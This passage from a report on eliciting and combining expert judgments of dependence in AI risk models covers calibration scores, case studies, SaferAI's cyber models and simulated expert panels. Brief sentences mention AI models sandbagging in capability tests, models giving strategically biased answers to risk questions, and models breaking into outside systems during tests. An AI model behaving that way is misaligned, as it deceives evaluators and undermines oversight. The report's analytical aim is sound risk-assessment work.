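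Another exclusion may be an accident of definition. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG ruled out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and the American lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions hold if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, so the exclusion removes that possibility.

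CFG also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left these out because misuse matters more for policy, though it says they are not unlikely. The share of CFG's scenarios in which two dangers appear together therefore doesn't show how likely those dangers are to coincide.

AI models have also begun to replace the experts who fill in the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses an AI-simulated panel to build a balance matrix for 2025 to 2050. It then adds random shocks to test whether the consistent scenarios survive when the world departs from the panel's scores. A simulated panel doesn't get tired after 90 questions, but if one model plays every expert, the panelists may all share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that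 a score is right.

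## How can dependence judgments be checked and combined?

An analyst can test the members of a panel, human or simulated, and give more weight to those who do well, instead of relying on agreement. Cooke's Classical Model does this for single quantities. But its scores are poor predictors of who can judge dependence, so researchers have developed a separate score for dependence.

### How the Classical Model scores experts

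In the Classical Model, an expert gives three percentiles for every quantity, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. Some quantities are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the expert doesn't.

The calibration score measures how plausible the true answers would be if the expert's percentiles were right. With 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. If the actual counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, a chi-square test gives a score of 0.83. If five answers fall in each range, the expert was far too confident and the score is about 0.0001.

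An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores differ so much between experts that one or two usually receive most of the weight.

This test does not cover how two quantities move together. An expert may give excellent ranges for hospital losses and for bank losses without knowing whether both tend to be high in the same years. In one air-pollution group, the Classical Model would have given all the weight to the participant who was well calibrated but poor at judging dependence.

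### A score for dependence

The dependence-calibration score is 1 minus the Hellinger distance between the expert's joint distribution and the true one. This distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also used it in the air-pollution experiment. In 2017, Werner and colleagues knew of no other score for dependence judgments.

If both distributions have a normal copula, only their correlation matrices matter. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, give the formula and prove some of its properties. With T for the true matrix, E for the expert's, and vertical bars for the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix:

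score = 1 − √(1 − |T|^(1/4) × |E|^(1/4) / |(T + E)/2|^(1/2))

For two quantities with correlation r, the determinant of the correlation matrix is 1 − r². Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the expert says 0.2. The determinants are then 0.64 and 0.96, and the average of the two matrices has a correlation of 0.4 and a determinant of 0.84. The fraction in the formula is 0.966, so the distance is 0.18 and the score is 0.82.

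| Stated correlation when the true one is 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 |

The score penalizes experts only lightly for understating a link. An expert who sees no link gets 0.75, while one who overstates the correlation by 0.3 gets 0.67. Even an expert who gets the sign wrong receives 0.55. If an analyst weighted two experts' answers of 0.6 and −0.6 by these scores, the second expert would get 36 percent of the weight and the combined correlation would be 0.17.

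A score of 0.82 can also be consistent with a serious error. Under a normal copula, if one loss is in its worst 5 percent, the probability that the other is too is 0.31 with a correlation of 0.6, but only 0.10 with a correlation of 0.2.

The Hellinger distance also works for yes/no events, with the same drawback. Suppose two defenses each fail with probability 0.1 and both fail with probability 0.05. An expert who thinks they are independent would put the probability of both failing at 0.01, a fifth of the true value, but still score 0.88. The score is high because the expert is nearly right about the most common outcome, neither defense failing. For rare failures, an analyst would do better to compare the expert's conditional probability with the true one.

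The formula printed in Werner and colleagues' review averages the two determinants, whereas the one above takes the determinant of the average matrix. The printed formula is probably a misprint. It would give a perfect score to an expert who said −0.6 when the truth was 0.6, because the two determinants are equal.

Scores also fall as the number of quantities grows. An expert who says 0.2 instead of 0.6 for each of four unrelated pairs scores 0.64, although each error is the same size as before. Scores can therefore be compared only between experts who answered the same questions.

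### Eight experts on Dutch rain

Morales-Nápoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of score in *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement for Risk Assessment*. Their eight experts ranged from a PhD student to full professors and worked in hydrology, climatology and meteorology. In late 2014 the experts answered 15 seed questions and 19 questions of interest. Most of these were about rain showers in the Netherlands, first for 1975–2013 and then for 2015–2053.

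All eight experts did badly on the seed questions. Expert 7 had the best calibration score, 0.0008, but analysts usually hope for more than 0.05. Because the weights depend only on how experts compare with each other, Expert 7 still received 70 percent of the weight and Expert 3 received the other 30 percent.

The dependence questions were about how much rain falls in a shower and how long the shower lasts, which had a rank correlation of 0.62 in Rotterdam. The experts estimated what share of showers in the top 5 percent for duration are also in the top 5 percent for rain. The actual share is about 60 percent. They also estimated what share of showers shorter than the median are in the top 5 percent for rain, and the actual share is about 0.2 percent. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues converted each answer to a correlation and scored it.

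| | Dependence score from long showers | Dependence score from short showers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 7 (70% of the Classical Model's weight) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Expert 3 (30%) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Expert 5 (0%) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Equal weights for all eight | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Weights based on the dependence score | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An expert who thought amount and duration were unrelated would score about 0.73, so Expert 7's answer about short showers was no better than that. Expert 5, who had no weight in the Classical Model, was almost exactly right. Expert 3 did fairly well on both kinds of test, so one expert can have both skills.

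Weighting the experts equally gave correlations of 0.26 and 0.33, about half the true value. Averaging couldn't fix this, because the experts mostly made the same mistake. All of them overestimated how often short showers bring a lot of rain, and most underestimated how often long ones do.

The combination in the last row only matches the best single expert in each column. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues used the same answers to choose the weights and to judge the result, so it had little chance of doing worse. A fairer test is to pick the best expert on one question and check that person's score on the other. Expert 3 did best on long showers and scored 0.85 on short ones, where equal weights scored 0.84. Expert 5 did best on short showers and scored 0.83 on long ones, where equal weights scored 0.81. Choosing the best expert by dependence score would therefore have been only slightly better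 than using equal weights.

### Seven experts on a river

Rongen and colleagues got more encouraging results from their experts. Seven specialists in water and flood risk judged how strongly peak flows in ten tributaries of the river Meuse are related. Each drew a Bayesian network in a program that immediately showed the correlations the network implied, and they finished within half an hour. Rongen and colleagues then compared the judgments for nine of the tributaries with records of 106 floods.

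The experts' dependence scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. These are low compared with the rainfall scores because nine tributaries have 36 correlations, and an expert can misjudge any of them. All seven experts scored above 0.15, which only 5 percent of randomly generated networks exceeded. But the random networks could have any positive correlations, so an expert who knew only that neighboring rivers tend to flood together would probably score higher than many of them.

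Only two of the seven experts reached the usual standard for calibration on single quantities. Those two ranked first and third on dependence, but the expert who ranked second worst on single quantities was second best on dependence. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.21, which could easily be due to chance with seven people.

Weighting by the dependence score made almost no difference. The weighted combination scored 0.437 and the equally weighted one 0.439, both close to the best individual. The best expert's dependence score was less than three times the worst expert's, so the weights were similar. By comparison, the best calibration score was about 30 million times the worst.

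Rongen and colleagues also searched for the weights that would have given the best result. To their surprise, the expert with the lowest dependence score received a lot of weight. That expert's correlations were too high, which offset the others' tendency to go too low. Each expert is scored individually, so the score doesn't account for whether their errors differ from everyone else's.

Weighting did improve on a simple average when the group included an invented expert with very poor answers. The score therefore seems less useful for ranking experts than for excluding those who do no better than chance. A reasonable rule would be to drop those experts and weight the others equally.

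### More experts or more methods?

Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, averaged estimates of correlations from different people and from different forms of question. Adding more people or more forms of question improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but adding people generally helped much more. Averaging only the estimates of people who did particularly well individually helped most. Werner and colleagues describe these as the people with the smallest average errors, so Winkler and Clemen may have chosen them using the same correlations they used to measure the improvement, as in the rainfall study. If so, the improvement would be smaller on new questions.

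Adding experts helps because their errors partly cancel, though less so when the errors are similar. The table shows this using an invented standard deviation of 0.3 for the error in each expert's estimate of a correlation.

| Correlation between experts' errors | One expert | Average of four | Average of nine | Average of any larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Approaches 0 |
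| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Never below 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | Never below 0.27 |

A person who answers a question in three forms is likely to make similar errors in all three, since the answers rest on the same knowledge. That is probably why adding methods helps less than adding people. Experts who share sources have the same problem. If nine specialists learned about AI-enabled attacks from the same few reports, their errors could easily have a correlation of 0.5, and the nine together would be less accurate than two who had worked from separate evidence. The nine would also agree, which might make the analyst more confident in the result.

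A facilitator can ask each expert what their answer is based on and look for people who rely on something else. This probably helps more than recruiting a tenth person from the same field. In the river study, adding experts beyond the third brought little further gain.

Averaging also works less well when several people are far off. In the air-pollution experiment, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that equally weighted combinations beat the best participant in only one of four cases. For the altered model, which ran against people's expectations, the equally weighted combinations scored 0.37, while the best individuals scored 0.52 and 0.60.

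### When experts agree on independence

Averaging experts' probabilities can create dependence that no expert believes in. Suppose two experts agree that two defenses fail independently, but one thinks each fails with probability 0.01 and the other thinks 0.19. On average, each defense fails with probability 0.1. The experts' probabilities for a double failure are 0.0001 and 0.0361, which average to 0.018, nearly twice the 0.01 that independence would give.

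This is the same effect as in the earlier example of fast and slow AI progress. If the first defense fails, the more pessimistic expert is probably right, so the second defense is more likely to fail too. The extra dependence is reasonable for an analyst who can't tell which expert is right.

Werner and colleagues likewise doubt that a combination must preserve independence, unless the independence follows from the structure of the problem. If the experts have agreed on a Bayesian network, for example, the analyst can keep its arrows and average only the probabilities. In this example, that gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But averaging also discards information about why the experts disagree. If they disagree because one expects much more skilled attackers, attackers' skill affects both defenses and should be a variable in the network.

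Averaging experts' correlation matrices always gives a valid correlation matrix, and if every expert gives a correlation of zero, the average is zero too. But averaging can lose conditional independence. Suppose two experts both think that two kinds of losses are related only through AI capability. One gives each loss a correlation of 0.2 with capability, which implies 0.04 between the losses. The other gives 0.8, which implies 0.64. The averages are 0.5 with capability and 0.34 between the losses. If capability were the only link, the correlation between the losses would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the averaged matrix implies a second link that neither expert proposed.

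The analyst must also decide which numbers to average. Suppose one expert thinks that refusal training fails with probability 0.1 and that, when it does, the filter also fails with probability 0.9, while another expert says 0.3 and 0.1. Their probabilities that both defenses fail are 0.09 and 0.03, which average to 0.06. Averaging each kind of answer first and then multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Neither method is obviously wrong, so analysts should report which one they used.

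### What published studies do

Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies that asked experts about dependence, some of them in more than one way. In 37 percent of cases, the study didn't describe how it combined the judgments. In 22 percent, it weighted the experts by performance, and in 19 percent it weighted them equally.

The number of experts was often unclear too. About a third of cases mentioned only "multiple" experts. Some 22 percent used fewer than five, and only 15 percent followed the usual advice to use five to ten.

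Even the performance-based weights may not have reflected experts' skill at judging dependence. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues describe their rainfall study as the first real application to combine experts' opinions using the dependence score. If they are right, the earlier studies probably set their weights by testing experts on single quantities.

### Seed questions for AI

Seed questions about dependence should be as close as possible to the questions of interest, as Rongen and colleagues advise. That is hard for AI because nobody knows how often catastrophic attacks coincide. The table lists four substitutes, and its last two columns are inferences about what a good score on each would mean.

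| Seed question | Would support trust in an expert's view of | Would not support trust in the expert's view of |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly are AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlated? | Which capabilities improve together | Whether attackers will use them or defenses will stop them |
| In a test of two defenses, what share of the attacks that pass the first also pass the second? | Which defenses share weaknesses | Attackers with other skills, or whether threats coincide |
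| If one AI event happens in the next few months, how likely is another? | How ordinary AI events affect each other | Rare or unprecedented events |
| Did two security incidents during AI tests have a common cause? | Which shared conditions make several companies vulnerable | How often joint failures happen |

**Benchmark scores** are the easiest to collect. Results for many models on nine benchmarks would give 36 correlations, as many as in the river study. But newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so an expert who answered 0.8 for every pair might get a high score without knowing anything about particular capabilities. An analyst can calculate the score for answering 0.8 every time and trust only experts who beat it. Comparing models released at about the same time would make the questions harder. The results also need to be unpublished, or experts could look them up.

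**Defense exercises** are the closest match for questions about defense failures. Before seeing the results, experts would estimate how often attacks that get past one defense also get past another, ideally for several pairs of defenses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers try 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the refusal training, and 40 of those also get past the filter. The correct answer is then about 0.4, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. A major update to either defense could make a good score outdated.

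**Conditional forecasts** could cover both threats and defenses, but a useful score takes many questions because a forecast can be scored only if its condition happens. If 100 questions each have a condition with a 20 percent chance, only about 20 can be scored. If the expert gave 0.7 for all of them, about 14 of the events should happen. But even if the true probability were 0.5, 14 or more would happen about 6 percent of the time, so 20 answers are barely enough to expose a large error. It helps to ask for the probability of the event both if the condition happens and if it doesn't, because the analyst can then always score one of the two answers. The difference between them also shows how much dependence the expert sees.

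**Security incidents** come closest to the failures that planners worry about. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into outside systems without authorization during tests. An analyst could test experts by asking them, before investigators publish their findings, whether two of these cases will turn out to share a cause, such as the same contractor, a similar mistake in setting up the test, or the same tendency in the models. There are too few incidents to calculate a correlation, and companies can disclose only those they notice. For now, the incidents are probably more useful as a source of common causes for experts to consider.

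Skill at estimating single quantities doesn't reliably carry over to estimating dependence, so skill at estimating one kind of dependence may not carry over to another. An analyst should therefore score experts separately on defenses and threats, and use each score only for questions of the same kind. None of the four substitutes comes close to testing whether an expert knows if two hostile groups will strike in the same year. For that question, equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on how well experts predicted benchmark scores.

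## How have AI risk studies handled dependence so far?

AI risk modelers rarely ask experts how strongly two things depend on each other. They build some of the dependence into other questions and leave out the rest. The most detailed examples come from the research organization SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

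### Nine models of cyberattacks

The nine models cover attackers ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to elite state hackers who spy on governments. Each model estimates a yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The models break the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining administrator rights, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics.

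Experts estimated each factor for attackers whose AI could solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. A typical question was how likely a group would be to complete a step if a given problem was the hardest its AI could reliably solve.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol but worked on only one of the study's nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. That model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and a reason for each. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

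In seven of the nine models, estimated losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing had the largest increase. Estimated losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

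### Which links the models include

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues criticizes most current risk models for assuming that their inputs are independent. Malcolm Murray, one of its authors, led the SaferAI studies, and his own models include some links between inputs but omit others. The last column of the table contains inferences.

| Link | Treatment in the cyber models | Likely effect on estimated risk |
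|---|---|---|
| AI capability and every other factor | Experts answer for a given benchmark level | Small |
| Success at one step and at the next | Experts assume the previous step succeeded | Small, or too low |
| Different ways to complete one step | Independent | Too high |
| Disagreement between experts | Each simulation run uses one expert's answers | Small |
| One expert's errors on different factors | Drawn separately | Too low |
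| Chance of success and number of attackers | Linked only through the benchmark level | Too low |

AI capability works like a common cause in a Bayesian network. More capable AI raises the chance of success at many steps at once. Fixing the benchmark level accounts for this, and the published results use fixed levels on both benchmarks. An analyst unsure of the two levels would also have to link them, since an AI that does well on one hacking benchmark will probably do well on the other.

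Experts estimated each attack step's chance of success on the assumption that the previous step had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that these estimates are enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because an attack fails if any step fails. This holds only if success at one step implies that all earlier steps succeeded, or if knowing how the earlier steps went would not change the estimate for the next one.

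An example with invented numbers shows how much dependence can matter. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of seven steps with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed at each step with probability 0.3. For any one attacker, the steps are independent.

| What the expert assumes at each step | Calculated chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other steps | 0.028 |
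| The previous step succeeded | 0.107 |
| All previous steps succeeded | 0.239 |

The last row is correct, because an attacker who has completed six steps is almost certainly skilled. An expert who pictures an attack that has already got this far will give answers close to that row, but one who considers only the previous step will underestimate the attack's probability by more than half. A facilitator could avoid this problem by saying "all previous steps" in the question.

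These answers are conditional probabilities, but they don't show how much dependence the experts see. An expert who gives a step a 0.75 probability of success if the previous step succeeds might give the same probability if the previous step fails. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't be used for other questions about how success at one step affects another.

The models treat different ways to complete a step as independent. Suppose attackers can enter a network through a stolen password or a software flaw, and each works with probability 0.4. The models then give them a 0.64 chance of getting in. If whatever stops one method also stops the other, the chance is only 0.4. Assuming independence can therefore make an attack look too likely when attackers need only one of several methods to work, and too unlikely when they need every step to succeed.

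**Disagreement between experts** creates dependence between factors. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 10 percent chance of success each, and another expects 1,000 attackers with a 40 percent chance. Their forecasts are 10 and 400 successful attacks, an average of 205. If half of the simulation's runs combined one expert's number of attackers with the other expert's chance of success, the average would fall to about 138. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking every factor in a run from the same expert.

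Murray and colleagues treat one expert's errors on different factors as unrelated. In their methodology, a computer draws a value for each factor from the expert's range, without correlating the draws. Suppose an attack must succeed at seven steps, and an expert thinks the success rate at each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. If the errors are unrelated, the attack's average probability of success is 0.0016. If the expert has misjudged defenders in general, so that all seven rates are low or all are high, the average is 0.014, more than eight times as high. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation that nuclear analysts account for when several estimates rest on the same data.

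Murray and colleagues note that the number of attackers should rise with the chance of success, since an easier crime attracts more people. They didn't measure this link. They mention copulas as a way to represent dependence whose cause is unknown, but left them out to keep the method simple.

### What happens when defenders respond?

The cyber models provide little information about dependence between defense failures, because they contain few separate defenses. A company's security affects the attackers' chance of success at each step, but the models don't include new measures that defenders might adopt in response to AI. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified AI model that anyone can download.

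Murray and colleagues suggest adding safeguards later by multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets around them. This assumes that getting past the safeguards is unrelated to success in the rest of the attack. Suppose half of attackers are skilled, get past the safeguards with probability 0.8 and then succeed with probability 0.3. For unskilled attackers, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875, but the correct probability of a successful attack is 0.125. The safeguards mostly stop attackers who would have failed anyway, so they reduce risk less than their overall success rate suggests.

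The nine scenarios are also linked to each other. In one, criminals steal passwords and sell them, often to ransomware groups, which are the attackers in two other scenarios. Better password theft would therefore lead to more ransomware. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining such models together, but in the published version they only approximate the damage buyers do with the passwords.

Underestimating what an AI can do is a common cause that could make all nine estimates too low. Testers may fail to bring out everything the AI can do, or it may deliberately perform badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Every model would then start from a benchmark level that was too low. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect that if the models included the probability of such a mistake, it would matter more than any other number in them. Agreement between the nine models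 wouldn't rule out the mistake, because all of them would share it.

### A network that includes defenses

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on when a government or company should act. AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards, but most are yes/no descriptions of what an AI can do, with no probabilities. The paper proposes basing thresholds on probabilities from a Bayesian network instead, so that a rising probability of serious harm could trigger an audit or delay a release. It uses phishing as its case study and doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

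The workshop paper describes this network as having separate variables for defenses. That makes it better suited than the SaferAI models to showing how defenses fail together. For example, AI that writes more convincing emails might get more of them past a spam filter and also fool more of the employees who read them. An analyst could represent this shared cause by drawing an arrow from email quality to each failure.

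Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert judgments with data by treating each judgment as a number of imaginary observations. An expert who estimates a failure probability of 0.3, with a weight of 20, counts as having seen 6 failures in 20 trials. The method is simple, but as data accumulate, estimates of dependence rely on expert judgment for longer than estimates of single failure rates do.

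Suppose an expert estimates a 0.3 probability that refusal training fails and a 0.3 probability that the filter fails once the training has failed, each with a weight of 20. A company then runs 100 test attacks, and 10 get past the training. Of those 10, 6 also get past the filter.

| Probability | Expert's imaginary cases | Test results | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fails | 6 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 0.13 |
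| Filter fails, given that the training failed | 6 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 |

The tests count five times as much as the expert in the first row but half as much in the second, because only 10 attacks reached the filter. If the expert underestimated the dependence, the company would need about 100 more attacks before the tests counted as much as the expert. The company could therefore give the expert's conditional probabilities less weight from the start.

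### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, studied shared weaknesses among alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI's own behavior safe. For each of seven techniques, they judged which of seven failure modes (conditions under which a technique may well fail) apply, and they put the 49 judgments in a table.

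Dependence matters because many safety plans combine several imperfect techniques. Suppose a developer uses ten layers of protection that each fail with probability 0.2. All ten fail together about once in ten million cases if their failures are independent, but once in five if they all fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of the layers add nothing. Even a rare shared weakness would dominate the risk. If one condition defeats all ten layers and occurs with probability 0.02, they fail together in at least one in fifty cases, however reliable they are otherwise.

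Dung and Mai's table resembles a beta-factor checklist without the points. It can show a developer which techniques share a weakness, and so which combinations are likely to work less well than expected. But the judgments are Dung and Mai's own, and the table gives no probabilities. Two techniques that share five rare failure modes may be less dependent than two that share one frequent one. The next step would be to ask a panel how likely each failure mode is and how often each technique would fail under it, which would turn the table into a Bayesian network with seven common causes.

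### Conditional estimates beyond cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they intend it to cover biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well. They describe related work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who make conditional estimates about catastrophic AI-enabled attacks. For example, Righetti and Halstead estimate how much the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesize a virus as complex as influenza.

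Such an estimate describes the dependence between a capability and a threat. An analyst could combine two such estimates to estimate the dependence between two threats, if both use the same condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability jumps next year with probability 0.3.

| | Without the jump | With the jump | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major biological attack | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
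| Major cyberattack | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Both, if the jump is their only link | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0052 |

If the attacks were independent, both would happen with probability 0.022 × 0.16 = 0.0035, so the shared jump makes the combination about one and a half times as likely. The true figure could be higher, because the attacks may have other causes in common, such as a war. Biologists and cybersecurity experts could each answer questions about their own field alone, so nobody would need to understand both. But they would have to agree on what counts as a jump, and so far each study has tended to choose a condition that suits its own subject.

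### When is dependence worth modeling?

Jackson and colleagues still see a practical case for leaving some links out, because very uncertain estimates may defeat the purpose of including them. If all 45 correlations in a ten-input model were off by about 0.25, the typical error in the stock-market pilot, including them could easily do more harm than good.

The argument is strongest against estimating every pair separately. With a single common cause, ten inputs need only ten numbers, one for each link between the cause and an input. The SaferAI method already allows for this by adding a shared parent, such as the attacker's skill, to several steps.

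That argument is weaker as a defense of leaving out the links that matter most. Suppose two necessary steps each succeed with probability 0.2, and experts think that if the first succeeds, the second succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance that both succeed is then between 0.04 and 0.16. A model that assumes independence gives 0.04, which looks more precise because it leaves out the experts' uncertainty about the link, but is the lowest value they consider plausible.

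How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model may be good enough to rank safety measures but not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Workshop participants also suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable.

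But even rankings can change. In the earlier shutdown valve example, a model that assumed independence would have ranked adding a third valve above reducing the shared cause of failure, which helped much more. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models with different assumptions to check whether they rank the options in the same order. To apply this to dependence, an analyst could run the same model once with independent inputs and once with a strong common cause. If the ranking stays the same, nobody needs to estimate the correlations, and if it changes, the analyst knows which links to ask experts about.

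### Can language models stand in for experts?

Simulated experts are attractive mainly because they make it practical to ask long lists of questions, and asking about dependence makes those lists longer. Murray and colleagues found that a human panel could need up to a month of part-time work for a single model, and few people know enough about both AI and the threat in question.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine humans on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The increase in total risk from AI was also much smaller in their estimates, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

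The large gap in the total comes from errors that go in the same direction. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 55 percent too low, their product is too low by a factor of eleven. Small errors can also compound. Seven probabilities that are each 6 percent too low give a chance of success that is 35 percent too low, but if some are too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel. Agreement on single estimates is therefore only weak evidence of agreement on risk.

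The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did. They may share the same blind spots, because all five were one language model, with one set of training data, given descriptions of different experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), the five would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. A second round of estimates didn't improve their answers, perhaps because they had little to learn from each other.

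In the SaferAI models, some of the dependence between factors comes from disagreement between experts, because a run that draws a pessimistic expert uses that expert's estimates for every factor. When the experts hardly disagree, as with the simulated experts, this dependence almost vanishes, and so do many of the worst outcomes. This may be one reason the humans' estimates of total risk had a heavier tail than the simulated experts' estimates. Eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts for the effect of AI, so their worst cases may be too mild.

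The simulated experts sometimes gave incoherent answers, saying that an AI able to solve a harder problem would help attackers less, even though their instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans were more consistent, but they saw all the problems together, which may have prompted them to give higher numbers for harder problems.

Circularity is another concern, because the systems estimating the risk are the same type as those being assessed. In the cyber models, they were the same system. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the current level of AI, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much an AI at that level would help criminals. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognize such questions and give strategically biased answers. Nothing in the cyber study suggests that this happened, but a model that misjudges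 its own abilities would make the same mistake in every scenario, whatever persona it was given.

Human review catches some errors. In one test, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model without AI, wrote reasons to support the new values, and told the reviewer that some values might be false. He questioned all three, although his only comment on the one raised from 70 to 90 percent was that it felt "a little high". The test had one reviewer and no false statements about dependence. Those would be harder to notice, since every individual probability can look reasonable even when a correlation is wrong.

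Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were divided over simulated experts. Some distrusted them because there is little evidence that their estimates are accurate, but there was also strong interest in testing whether they could replace human panels. Policymakers may also trust human judgment more than a language model's forecasts, even where the two are equally accurate.

The existing tests of simulated experts compare single estimates, trends and totals. None checks a simulated expert's estimate of how one failure changes the probability of another, which is the most important question for dependence. Companies could run such a test using results from defense exercises that no language model has seen. Until someone does, simulated experts could reasonably go through all 45 pairs of inputs in a ten-input model and suggest which ones a human panel should discuss. A poor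 suggestion would waste some of the panel's time but wouldn't enter the risk estimate, although the panel could still miss a link that the language model had overlooked.

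## Can such estimates be used for AI threats without precedent?

Human and simulated panels both lack past AI catastrophes on which to base their estimates. Terrorism analysts argued about similar problems well before AI misuse became a common concern. Some of their objections have good replies, but most of these replies involve asking the experts for less demanding judgments, which are enough for only some decisions.

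### Judging what nobody has seen

Experts get no feedback on AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for the whole field, in which nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without comparing it to real outcomes, but people build these models to prevent those outcomes.

One reply is that an event without precedent often has parts with precedents. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* makes this point about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Attackers had used airplanes as weapons before, and terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993. Zelikow, the director of the 9/11 Commission, called the misreading of such signs a "failure of imagination". In 2000 an expert had no past attacks of that kind to count but could have listed the conditions for one. However, the relevant signs are much easier to pick out in hindsight,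 because most signs of that sort lead to nothing.

The reply works better for defense failures than for threats, because engineers can check what two defenses share without having seen them fail together. Analysts can also test parts of a risk model, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. For example, they can compare the model's prediction with the result of an uplift study that measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers. There is no such test for whether two threats will arrive together, so a plan shouldn't depend on an exact number for how likely that is.

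### Attackers who do their own research

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the methods of safety engineering are misleading for terrorism because an attacker, unlike a pump, might study the defender's risk assessment.

In their main example, attackers can carry out plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the obvious choice for the attackers, so under a conventional analysis, the defender should prepare heavily for B.

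But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work. They then use B if it will work and try A if it won't. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's assumptions. In the last row, the attackers choose A if both plans would work and don't attack if neither would.

| What attackers can find out | Prepare heavily for A | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
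|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The attackers' research makes the threat depend on whether the defense fails. In the second row, they use B with probability 0.6 and it always succeeds, so the probability of a successful B attack is 0.6. An analyst who multiplied the probability that they use B by B's 60 percent success rate would get 0.36.

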